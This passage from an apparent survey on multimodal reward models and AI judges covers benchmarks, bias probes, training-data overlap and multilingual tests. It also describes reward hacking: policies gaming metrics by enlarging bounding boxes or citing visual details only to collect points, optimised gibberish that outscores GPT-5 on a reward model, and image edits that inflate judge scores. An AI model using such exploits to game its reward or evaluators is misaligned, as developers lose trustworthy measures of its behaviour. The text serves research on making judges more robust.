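Image editing always leaves some doubt about whether the edit worked. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this problem with GridWM-Judge, a benchmark built in a simulator. The judge receives pictures of an agent moving through a small grid world and decides whether the agent completed its task. The simulator tracks the position of every object, so it can determine the correct verdict automatically.

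In one environment, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. A planner first produces a successful run. The benchmark then moves or removes the goal at the start and replays the same actions, which now fail. A third version hides some early evidence, such as the key, but the run still succeeds.

Other changes affect only the presentation. They reverse the order of the frames, add noise, alter the colours, or suggest in the prompt that the run may have succeeded or failed. A sound judge should change its verdict when the goal moves but not when the presentation changes.

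The original benchmark has 1,202 items in five tasks, including separate tests of whether models can describe a scene and predict the result of an action. The main test of changed facts also shows the judge a successful example, from which it must work out the goal. With $G$ pairs of runs, the intervention discrimination rate is

$$\text{IDR} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{accepts the successful run and rejects the failed one}\big]$$

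Unlike the VGS, it gives no credit to a judge that reverses the two verdicts. The table gives percentages for an expanded set of 432 pairs.

| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Mean accuracy | Both verdicts right (IDR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2 | 63.7 | 80.5 | 61.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.0 | 53.0 | 62.5 | 32.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.3 | 93.3 | 52.3 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 100.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |

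Tossing a coin for each run would get both verdicts right 25% of the time. Qwen3-32B accepted everything, so it would pass any stability test even though its verdict stayed the same when the outcome changed. It also scored zero for locating the agent and identifying visible objects in the scene-description task, which suggests that it used almost no information from the images.

Claude's IDR was low for a different reason. It rejected nearly every run, but when it did accept a success, it rejected the matching failure 78% of the time. On a separate set of 98 pairs, asking for a structured verdict instead of a direct answer raised its IDR from 22% to 54%, while asking for a structured rationale raised it only to 37%. With the structured verdict, Claude accepted 69% of successes instead of 26%, and its rejection of failures fell only from 94% to 82%. So its low score under the direct prompt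 came partly from how strictly it answered, much like Llama's unchanged verdicts on ScienceQA.

Presentation mattered too, though the evidence is less clear. In 1,080 matched comparisons across the original judges, reversing the frames made 136 correct verdicts wrong and 92 wrong verdicts correct. Noise and colour changes had smaller effects. None of the 180 separate comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

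Showing the frames as separate images instead of one storyboard changed 36% of verdicts on successful runs. The prompts and run dates also differed between these two formats, so the layout may not have caused all the changes.

Results from the grid world may not hold in richer scenes. In Habitat, a simulator of 3D indoor spaces, Gemini 3 Flash still accepted 97% of successful runs but rejected only 21% of failures. Its IDR was 20%, compared with 61% in the grid world. GPT-5.4's IDR fell from 32% to 16%.

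Zhang and colleagues tested how much of the difficulty came from reading the pictures by giving two judges written facts about each run instead, such as what the simulator recorded about objects and the agent. The facts did not include the exact goal or whether the run had succeeded. On 98 pairs, this change raised GPT-5.4's IDR from 47% to 77% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 93%.

Better access to the facts helped in these runs, which fits Khanbayov and Kurban's warning that a judge can fail a counterfactual test without ignoring the image. But the written facts also made the goal easier to infer. GPT-5.4 identified the goal correctly 91% of the time with the written facts and 41% with the pictures, so some of the failures came from not knowing what the agent was supposed to do.

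## How the exploits differ from those of text-only reward models

Researchers first found many of the weaknesses of multimodal judges in text-only reward models. Comparing the two shows which text-only defences should still work with images and which failures need separate tests.

### What text-only suites test

Most text-only probes keep an answer's content fixed and change something that shouldn't affect its score. Testers pad the answer, reformat it or swap the order in which a judge sees two answers. They also test for authority bias, which *BiasScope* (2026) defines as relying too much on famous names, institutions or phrases such as "studies show", whether or not the content is accurate. *BiasScope* also lists a related bias, in which a judge rates the same text differently when told that experts have polished it.

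*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) combines changes of style with real errors. GPT-4o wrote most of the right and wrong answers, so a reward model can't succeed just by recognising the stronger author. Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. For chat questions, the short correct answers average 40 tokens and the detailed ones without Markdown average 351.

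The right and wrong answers are each written in three styles, and pairing every version of one with every version of the other gives nine comparisons. Easy accuracy is the average over the three comparisons in which the right answer has the more elaborate style. Normal accuracy covers the three in which the styles match, and hard accuracy covers the three in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on all three accuracy measures.

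In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 points to the correct statement that Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in physics, illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to a copy with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong statement.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use surface edits during training as well. They neutralise the formatting, wordiness or tone of the preferred answer and measure how far its lead over the rejected answer moves. The pair's weight in training is then

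$$w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s)$$

where $s$ is the average change in the lead, plus a penalty for edits that reverse the preference. If a single edit cuts the lead from 1.2 points to 0.9, the weight is 0.7. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench in percent.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
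| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, standard training | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, standard training | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4 | 78.0 | 54.4 |

The Skywork model had the highest average accuracy of the models tested in 2024, but it did worse than guessing on hard pairs, where the wrong answer had the better style. SOLAR did better on hard pairs than on easy ones, which suggests that it has the opposite style bias, a preference for plainer answers.

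DynaCF improved accuracy on hard pairs with almost no loss on easy ones, but it only brought the 4B model up to chance on the hard pairs. When the researchers calculated the weights once, before training, hard accuracy fell to 38.5%, presumably because the model had not yet learned the shortcuts the weights were meant to counter. They did not test the method on multimodal reward models.

*RM-Bench* also compared four reward models with the policies trained on them. Higher hard accuracy on chat questions correlated with less style bias in the policy, although four models is a small sample.

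Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, tested four other changes (extra length, capital letters, repetition and misspelling) on two safety datasets. Their method, REFORM, uses the reward model's own scores to find answers that it misjudges, then adds corrected pairs to its training data. The reward models became more robust to the four changes on average, but did slightly worse on capital letters.

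REFORM starts from only 5% of the original pairs, but the published datasets grow by about 10% because each pair can supply a variant of both answers. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each test set has 512 pairs, so these drops amount to three and nine fewer correct verdicts.

### High scores for meaningless text

All these probes use text that a person could read. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write responses that would score highly on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on the text benchmark RewardBench 2. The responses were gibberish, but in two versions of the experiment, 97.6% and 100% of them scored higher than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. They averaged 33.6 and 43.8, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5.

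Random strings averaged −3.4 and never beat GPT-5's answers, so the high scores came from particular strings that optimisation had found, rather than from a failure on all unfamiliar input. The experiment had no penalty for drifting away from ordinary language, so normal training would be less likely to go this far. But a related failure had already appeared with images, when captioners trained on CLIP's score produced garbled text.

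### Carried over, made worse or new

Multimodal judges show much the same length and position biases as text-only ones. In *Judging the Judges* (2025), which tested vision-language models on answers about charts, LLaVA-Critic-7B was the most accurate judge and also had the highest length bias. Lee and colleagues found that judges varied widely in how much the order of the answers affected them. *Flex-Judge* (2025) reports that one of its judges, FLEX-Omni-7B, favoured the first answer, so its developers randomised the order. The Flex-Judge models' length preferences were close to people's, which suggests that length bias is not inevitable.

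Text-only judges also prefer detail and are swayed by explanations. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* cites text-only work in which persuasive wording raised the scores of wrong solutions. When the input includes an image, though, a false detail may contradict only the image, in which case a judge that doesn't check the image can't catch it.

Other exploits require an image. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that changes to an image too slight for people to notice can raise the score a judge gives it. The judges in that study rated the quality or safety of the images themselves, not written answers about them.

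| Group | Exploit | Example | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried over | Length | The most accurate chart judge had the highest length bias | The policy |
| Carried over | Position | FLEX-Omni-7B favoured the first answer | Whoever orders the answers |
| Made worse | Detail | A judge preferred an invented park name to a refusal to name the park | The policy |
| Made worse | Explanations | Judges rejected 42% of wrong answers shown alone and 30% shown with a plain justification | The policy |
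| Needs an image | Missing image | GPT-5.1 gave an answer about a number spiral 10 out of 10 with a black image | Whoever supplies the image |
| Needs an image | Unrelated image | A Qwen judge praised budget figures beside a photograph of elephants | Whoever supplies the image |
| Needs an image | Misread attribute | GPT-4o read 5,200 million likes as 5.2 million and rejected the right answer | The policy |
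| Needs an image | Words in the picture | LLaVA-Critic-7B changed its scores when text appeared on the image | Whoever supplies the image |
| Needs an image | Altered pixels | Slight changes to an image raised its score | Whoever supplies the image |

The last column matters in training because a policy that only writes answers can't blank or alter the image. Of the exploits that need an image, it can use only the judge's misreadings. The missing-image and unrelated-image tests, two of the nine changes in Lee and colleagues' benchmark, are mainly useful for showing that a judge doesn't need the picture. But a policy that generates images or controls what appears on a screen can change the evidence as well as the claim.

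The evidence that adding text to an image can exploit a judge is weaker than the evidence for the other exploits. Across all judges, adding such text shifted an answer that had scored 8 by roughly 0.9 points. Lee and colleagues report enough average variance between runs that scoring the same input twice could produce a shift of that size. LLaVA-Critic-7B provides better evidence because its scores moved by about as much despite a reported variance of 0.0 between runs. But the measure ignores direction, so it doesn't show that the added text raised the scores.

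The "made worse" label is based more on reasoning than on measurement, because none of these studies put the same invented details or explanations into matched text-only and image-based questions. The closest evidence comes from Zou and colleagues, who found that judges favored informative answers more strongly when they could not see the image.

### Why checking the text can't be enough

Suppose two answers differ only in calling a laptop black or silver. Both read equally well, and only the photograph can settle which is true. Let $p$ be the share of cases with this same prompt and pair of answers in which the first answer is right. A check that never sees the image has no basis for changing its verdict from one case to the next, so it can be right at most $\max(p, 1-p)$ of the time. Over a whole test set,

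$$\text{Acc}_{\text{text only}} \le \mathbb{E}\big[\max(p,\,1-p)\big]$$

If black and silver laptops are equally common, the limit for a text-only check is 50%. If, say, 80% were silver, the check could reach 80% by always accepting "silver", but it would be wrong about every black laptop. A better language model could estimate $p$ more accurately but couldn't exceed the limit. Removing style bias wouldn't help either, because "black" and "silver" have the same tone and formatting and nearly the same length.

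The Schrödinger's cat sentences also differ by only one word, but a judge that knows enough physics can tell from the text that "entanglement" is wrong. For that judge, $p$ is 0 or 1 and the limit is 100%. More knowledge can fix this kind of error in a text-only reward model, but general knowledge is not enough to determine the colour of the laptop in a particular photograph.

The limit is low only when the wording contains no clues to which option is better. The caption tests before SugarCrepe and the preference datasets that Li, Wen and colleagues used did contain such clues, so text-only checks are worth running. They can catch contradictions and answers that don't address the question. But if a policy learned to avoid those clues, the remaining errors would be ones that only the image can reveal.

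### A summary and its source

The nearest text-only task is checking a summary against an article. "Profits rose" and "profits fell" may be equally plausible to a judge that hasn't read the article, and any check that doesn't use the article has the same limit. The argument therefore applies to any claim about evidence supplied with the question, whether that evidence is an image or text.

Checking whether claims are supported is also hard when the evidence is text. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) introduces FaithJudge, which shows a judge nine other summaries of the same article, with human notes on their unsupported claims, before it assesses the tenth. These examples made detection much more accurate, while existing automatic methods still lagged. The multimodal reward model in *MM-RLHF* also improved greatly when given human notes on the answers.

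People can find this comparison fairly easy, at least when the answers differ clearly. *RAG-Zeval* (2025) uses questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. ChatGPT answered each question once with the page's text and once without it, and two annotators agreed 95% of the time on which answer was more faithful to the page.

Images add the risk that the judge misperceives the evidence. The words of an article reach the judge as written, even if it overlooks or misinterprets them, but a picture first passes through a visual encoder, which may lose the detail in dispute. In the grid-world experiments, judges did much better with written facts than with pictures, though perception was only part of the reason.

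The other difference is that the evidence and the claim are in different forms. FaithJudge's notes can refer to a passage in the source, and a judge can compare the passage's wording directly with the summary. With a picture, the judge must put what it sees into words, or some internal equivalent, before comparing it with the claim. That step can introduce an error or leave out the disputed detail, as the caption in the park example did. Marking a region of the picture is the closest equivalent to quoting a passage, but in the JUPE experiments a correctly placed red box made judges accept more wrong answers.

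Lee and colleagues found that judges penalised an unrelated question far more than an unrelated image. This suggests that the difference in form matters, although the prompt also directed the judges to the question.

### Where a survey places multimodal cases

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe rewards as a lossy compression of what people want. Behaviours that people would value very differently can then receive the same score. The survey sorts reward hacking by what the policy exploits:

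- Feature level: surface traits such as length, politeness and formatting.
- Representation level: shortcuts that skip the reasoning or perception a task needs.
- Evaluator level: blind spots in the reward model or judge.
- Environment level: the tests, logs or tools through which the reward is measured.

It lists multimodal tasks at the representation level, alongside reasoning tasks. For example, a model may solve a geometry problem from the diagram or guess the answer from the text, and a reward that checks only the final answer gives a correct answer the same score either way.

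The survey describes multimodal models that guess from language without using the image, write false intermediate steps, or game a particular metric. For example, a policy asked to draw a box around an object can game the metric by enlarging the box to cover the whole image, so that it always includes the target. The "evidence hacking" category from the safety-training experiments resembles the first two patterns, because the policy mentions visual details only to collect points.

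The survey gives three causes of these exploits. Rewards often check only the final answer, models learn more easily from language than from images, and reward models or fixed rules measure visual understanding incompletely. Only the second is specific to multimodal models, since the first also applies to rewards for text-only reasoning and the third to any imperfect reward.

The representation level suits rewards that check only a final answer. When a judge receives the image and the whole answer but still accepts a false detail, the failure looks more like a blind spot at the evaluator level. The difference affects the choice of remedy. A policy that skips the image might improve if training required it to describe the image first, as one method in the survey does, but a judge that misses false details could still reward a false description.

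## Why multimodal test sets are hard to keep representative

A test set is representative if its images, questions and errors occur in roughly the same proportions as when the reward model scores the current policy's answers. A probe can show that a weakness exists without being representative. But to know how often the weakness will matter, a developer needs a test set that resembles the policy's answers, or at least needs to know how the two differ.

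Let $a_k$ be a judge's accuracy on pairs with errors of type $k$, $t_k$ the share of those errors in the test, and $q_k$ their share among the policy's answers. Then

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{test}} = \sum_k t_k a_k, \qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{use}} = \sum_k q_k a_k$$

VL-RewardBench has 531 tags for errors about whether an object is present and 69 for wrong attributes. A hypothetical judge that is right on 90% of the first kind and 60% of the second would score 87% on this mix, but only 75% on outputs from a policy that made both errors equally often.

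Training can widen the gap. If training on this judge's rewards removed nine in ten of the policy's invented objects but none of its wrong colours, the judge's accuracy on the remaining errors would fall to 63%, even though the judge had not changed.

### Test pairs that also appear in training data

Multimodal datasets borrow images from one another, so a reward model may have trained on part of its test set. Li, Fan and colleagues searched for near-identical images and identical prompts, and found that 326 of the 1,247 VL-RewardBench pairs they used, or 26%, overlapped with RLAIF-V, a common training set that is also one of the benchmark's sources. Multimodal RewardBench shared only 18 pairs with RLAIF-V.

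Models fine-tuned on RLAIF-V scored 80% on the shared pairs, while models not trained on it scored 60% to 64%. The fine-tuned models had no lead on the other 921 pairs. These results for three 2B reward models show that the overlap can even reverse a ranking.

| Training | All pairs | Pairs not shared with RLAIF-V |
|---|---|---|
| Full model on 15,000 RLAIF-V pairs | 73.5% | 72.7% |
| Small linear layer on 15,000 altered captions | 70.9% | 74.7% |
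| Small linear layer on 15,000 RLAIF-V pairs | 66.0% | 67.2% |

The last row implies an accuracy of about 63% on the shared pairs, so the small layer gained little from training on RLAIF-V. It has only 2,048 adjustable parameters, and so little capacity to memorise particular answers. This suggests that memorisation explains much of the full model's advantage.

Deleting the shared pairs seems to make the test easier, though. The layer trained on altered captions scored only about 60% on them, which suggests they are harder than the rest.

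In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a scalar reward model on 317,000 preference pairs, including 83,124 from RLAIF-V. They report that it scored 94.2% on VL-RewardBench's hallucination group, compared with 80.0% for Skywork-VL Reward, the best model from another team in their comparison. It scored an unremarkable 60.4% on the reasoning group, whose pairs were new to VL-RewardBench. Overlap between the training data and the benchmark probably contributed to this difference, but they didn't test for it.

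Memorised pairs can't be the whole explanation. A second model from the same team was trained on only 10,000 of the preference pairs and still scored 90.2% on hallucination. If those pairs were a random sample, its training set included about 3% of the RLAIF-V data. The model may have become better at spotting hallucinations, or it may have learned how RLAIF-V's rejected answers tend to read, which a search for duplicates wouldn't reveal. The scores are also uncertain, because the first model's group results imply an overall accuracy of about 84%, but the paper reports 76.3%.

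### Tests built from older models' mistakes

To keep VL-RewardBench from becoming outdated quickly, Li, Wei and colleagues used pairs that four small models misjudged, which they expected would expose more fundamental limitations. They avoided collecting pairs that the best models of 2024 misjudged, because newer models would soon solve them and some would reflect one model's quirks. But three of the four small models were LLaVA models, so some of the shared failures may be specific to that family.

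Most of the benchmark's difficulty has not proved fundamental. The best model at its launch scored 67.2%. *Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026), a study of judges in 25 languages, found that GPT-5 scored 81.7% on the English version.

The choice of pairs still affects how judges compare. In the same study, Gemma-3-27B scored 50.2% on VL-RewardBench in English while Qwen3-VL-8B scored 62.9%, but on Multimodal RewardBench they scored 63.3% and 63.2%. Laskar and colleagues suggest that Gemma struggles with VL-RewardBench's particular tasks. Gemma may also share more of the four small models' mistakes, and these results aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

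Hard pairs can also make a bias look larger. Reversing the order of the answers changed Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy by an average of 36.4 points on the translated VL-RewardBench but by only 0.9 points on a set of chart questions. A judge that can't tell which answer is better may rely more on position. Measuring position bias on only one of these sets would give a developer a poor estimate of its size on the other.

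### New benchmarks with old answers

A newly published benchmark can contain answers from older models. For its chart questions, *Lost in Translation* (2026) uses answers that Gemini 1 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku wrote for a 2024 study. A judge that catches these models' mistakes may still miss those of a newer policy, which are likely to be rarer and less obvious.

Li, Fan and colleagues provide the best evidence that the source of the answers matters. Their scoring layer trained on a policy's own mistakes was better at choosing that policy's captions, despite a lower VL-RewardBench score. They found a similar pattern with image generation, where Qwen-Image produced 12 pictures for each of 160 difficult prompts and an object detector checked the objects, counts, colours and positions.

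A randomly chosen picture passed the check 76.5% of the time, while a perfect selector would have reached 95.6%. An 8B scoring layer trained on 3,000 pairs of the generator's own successes and failures beat random choice by 5.4 points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 10.3). Layers trained on pictures with planted errors gained 2.5 points, and one trained only on altered captions did 6.5 points worse than random. However, the same detector supplied both the training labels and the final score, so the 5.4-point gain may partly reflect the detector's biases.

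These experiments compare one model's errors with errors from other sources, so they don't isolate the effect of age. A better fit to the policy doesn't have to lower benchmark accuracy. A 4B layer trained first on altered captions and then on 2,400 verified pairs scored 69.0% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 68.0% for a layer trained on altered captions alone.

### Edits that are easy to make and check

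Altering the text of a test item takes little computing time. Li, Fan and colleagues' program built about 22,000 altered captions in 10 seconds on one processor core. Making 1,212 pairs of pictures took 5 hours of GPU time, or about 15 seconds per pair, not counting the time needed to check whether the pictures showed the intended difference.

The cost encourages testers to use changes that a program can make and a person can confirm at a glance. Here, the changes were to objects, colours, counts, sizes and positions. Khanbayov and Kurban made similarly narrow counterfactual edits, and they dropped everyday photographs because too many edits to them failed review. Neither method covers subtler claims, such as whether a person looks worried or whether a chart supports the conclusion drawn from it.

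Even among simple edits, the mix of edit types affects a model's score. A 2B layer trained to recognise planted errors picked the correct picture 94.4% of the time when the other picture showed a different object, but 71.4% of the time when the difference was a near miss, such as a changed colour or count. This reward model would therefore score much higher on a test made mostly of object swaps than on one made of near misses.

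### How quickly the groups become too small

Lee and colleagues sorted the 1,804 samples in MM-JudgeBias into four task types and 12 domains. Testing every task type in every domain would leave an average of about 38 samples per combination. They instead assigned each domain to a single task type, which gives an average of 150 samples per domain, from 77 for code and symbols to 250 for specialist knowledge.

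Those samples are also divided among nine changes to the input and three levels of difficulty. The table assumes an even spread and shows the 95% margin of error for a measured accuracy of 80%. MM-JudgeBias reports changes in score instead of accuracy, so the margins are only a guide.

| Division | Groups | Average samples per group | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | 12 | 150 | ±6 points |
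| Domain and input change | 108 | 17 | ±19 points |
| Domain, input change and difficulty | 324 | 6 | ±33 points |
| Domain, input change and 25 languages | 2,700 | Fewer than 1 | None possible |

A benchmark can estimate the average effect of a black image without filling every cell, but it needs enough samples in individual cells to show, for example, that a judge detects missing photographs but not missing tables. With 100 samples per cell, the last row would require 270,000 samples.

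The designers also chose the proportions. About 35% of the samples involve extracting information from text, charts, tables or screens, and only 16% test general perception or spatial layout. Lee and colleagues wanted varied, difficult samples because easy questions might not reveal a judge's biases. That is sensible for a probe, but it means the overall score doesn't estimate how often a judge would fail on ordinary requests.

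### Judges in 25 languages

Laskar and colleagues built MM-JudgeBench to test whether judges work in languages other than English. It contains about 31,000 pairs from VL-RewardBench and 30,000 from OpenCQA, a dataset of questions about charts. Gemini 3 Pro translated the questions and answers into 24 languages. When a translation scored low on automatic measures, a person checked it by translating it back, and the team redid or removed bad translations.

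The researchers tested 22 judges. The table shows accuracy in percent on the VL-RewardBench part. The researchers added Kazakh as their low-resource language, one with relatively little training text.

| Judge | Average of 25 languages | English | Kazakh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.3 | 81.7 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.7 | 78.6 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.2 | 62.9 | 58.5 |
| InternVL-3.5-14B | 58.8 | 62.0 | 53.3 |
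| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 51.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 45.0 | 50.2 | 40.1 |

GPT-5 was almost equally accurate in every language, while InternVL and Gemma lost 9 to 10 points between English and Kazakh. English wasn't always the easiest language. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, did better in French, scoring 58.3%. The researchers counted replies in an unreadable format as wrong, so some low scores may partly reflect formatting.

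One published example shows that a model can reject an invented detail in one language and accept it in another. The photograph shows a dog tied to a bench, and one answer claims that the bench is inscribed "WATSON BOWL". Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rejected this answer in English, calling the inscription a hallucination, but preferred it in French and praised it for identifying the inscription.

Poor translation could produce some of these differences. When Laskar and colleagues used two weaker translators, Qwen3-VL-32B's average accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.4% with one and 58.1% with the other. Its Kazakh score with the best translator was 62.0%, so a bad translation can lower accuracy more than the switch to Kazakh did. The ranking of the Qwen judges stayed the same with all three translators, which they take as evidence that the cross-language patterns are real. The stable ranking supports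 comparisons between judges better than comparisons between languages.

The chart part is also limited because OpenCQA has no preference labels. GPT-5 supplied them, so the 15 open models' scores measure how often they agree with GPT-5. In a check of 300 samples, at least two of three human annotators agreed with GPT-5's label 93.5% of the time. On charts too, most of the open models scored highest in English and lowest in Kazakh.

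Translation also leaves the images unchanged. MM-JudgeBench can test whether a judge correctly handles a Kazakh question about an image from an English-language dataset, but not how it would handle the photographs, documents and signs that people in Kazakhstan would submit.

The team also translated Multimodal RewardBench into a training set of more than 100,000 pairs. After training on this set, Qwen3-VL-8B improved by 14% on the translated VL-RewardBench. But Multimodal RewardBench is no longer a fair test for a reward model trained this way, because the training data contains the benchmark's answers.

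### Sound, video and 3D objects

Omni-RewardBench, the test set that Jin and colleagues released with their reward models, has 3,725 human-labelled pairs in nine tasks involving text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Each pair comes with a written criterion that the judge must use to choose the better answer. The table gives average accuracy in percent without ties.

| Task | Average accuracy |
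|---|---|
| Text answers to text requests | 78.4 |
| Answers about video | 73.8 |
| Answers about images | 68.6 |
| Answers about audio | 66.4 |
| Video generated from text | 66.6 |
| Images generated from text | 64.6 |
| 3D objects generated from text | 63.5 |
| Image editing | 58.1 |
| Audio generated from text | 52.6 |

The last result is close to guessing, but it covers only six judges, since most of the models tested couldn't process sound. All the audio clips came from one generator, Tango, and all the 3D objects came from one other model. These scores may therefore reflect the difficulty of comparing two outputs from the same generator as much as the difficulty of judging sound or 3D objects in general.

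A test may not need to cover every medium separately. Across models, scores on text, image and video understanding correlated at 0.8 to 0.9, and Jin and colleagues' scalar model reached 66.4% on generated audio without training on audio preferences. A strong judge in one medium is thus likely to be relatively strong in another, but the correlations don't show that it has the same weaknesses in both. For example, a video judge may ignore the order of events, which a test with single images can't reveal.

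### Problems shared with text-only tests

Most of these causes also affect text-only reward models. Their test pairs can leak into training data, filters can tie a test to the models used to build it, and the answers in a test can stop resembling newer ones. Covering more languages and subjects also leaves fewer items in each group.

A new text item may need only a prompt and answers, but a new multimodal item also needs a suitable picture, and the easy way to get one is to reuse a public picture. Images also make it harder to check for overlap, because an image can be cropped or resized and a different photograph can show nearly the same scene.

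Valid counterfactual edits are harder to make in images than in text. A tester can reverse a fact in an article by rewriting a sentence, as long as the rest of the article still agrees with it. Reversing a fact in a photograph may require new shadows, reflections and textures, and the judge must be able to detect the change.

### Keeping a test useful

Keeping test items private is the most direct defence against training overlap, but private items become outdated just as public ones do, and they make results harder to compare. For example, Multimodal RewardBench withholds its 500 toxicity pairs, so later researchers can usually test only the other 4,711. GPT-4o's overall accuracy is 71.5% on the full set and 72.8% on the released pairs, a difference larger than some published gaps between models.

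Unlike private collections, simulated scenes can supply any number of new items with exact labels. Their weakness is realism, since judges that handled a simple grid world did much worse in simulated rooms. They are better for testing whether a judge responds to a changed fact than for estimating how often it will err on users' photographs.

Published blind baselines address a narrower problem by showing how much of a test a model can solve from the wording alone, as they did for the caption tests before SugarCrepe. They need updating as text-only models improve.

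Reporting results by subgroup takes almost no extra work and can change the conclusion. Li, Fan and colleagues found that their 2B scoring layer beat the 8B one on Multimodal RewardBench, 70.8% to 65.9%. The lead came from the safety and bias items, where the 2B layer scored 99.8% and the 8B layer 18.7%. The researchers traced this gap to answer length. On these items, the 2B layer's scores tended to fall as answers got longer, while the 8B layer's tended to rise. On the five categories they considered reliable, the 8B layer led, 65.8% to 60.2%.

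Subgroup scores also let developers adjust a public result to their own policy. They can label the errors in a sample of the policy's answers by type and use the proportion of each type as $q_k$ in the formula above. This corrects for a test with too many invented objects, just as balanced groups corrected for the share of misleading pairs in Zou and colleagues' experiments. It can't correct for errors that the test lacks, or for subgroups with too few items to give a reliable score.

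Of these remedies, only collecting fresh answers from the current policy deals directly with its changing mistakes. Annotating a VL-RewardBench pair took about 65 seconds. At that rate, one person could label 500 new pairs in about nine hours, enough to estimate an accuracy near 80% to within 3.5 points. A strong policy's errors would probably take longer to find, and a second annotator would double the work. Automatic labelling is faster but is biased towards the objects, colours and counts that detectors can check. The prompts and images should also come from the intended use, because new answers to old benchmark questions would update only part of the test.

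For a developer about to train a policy, fresh answers are probably more useful than another large public benchmark. Public tests remain better for comparing reward models from different teams, as long as researchers keep running them on new judges. The newest judges in MM-JudgeBias were Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and later probes tested models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. No probe results appear to be available yet for the frontier models released since September 2026.
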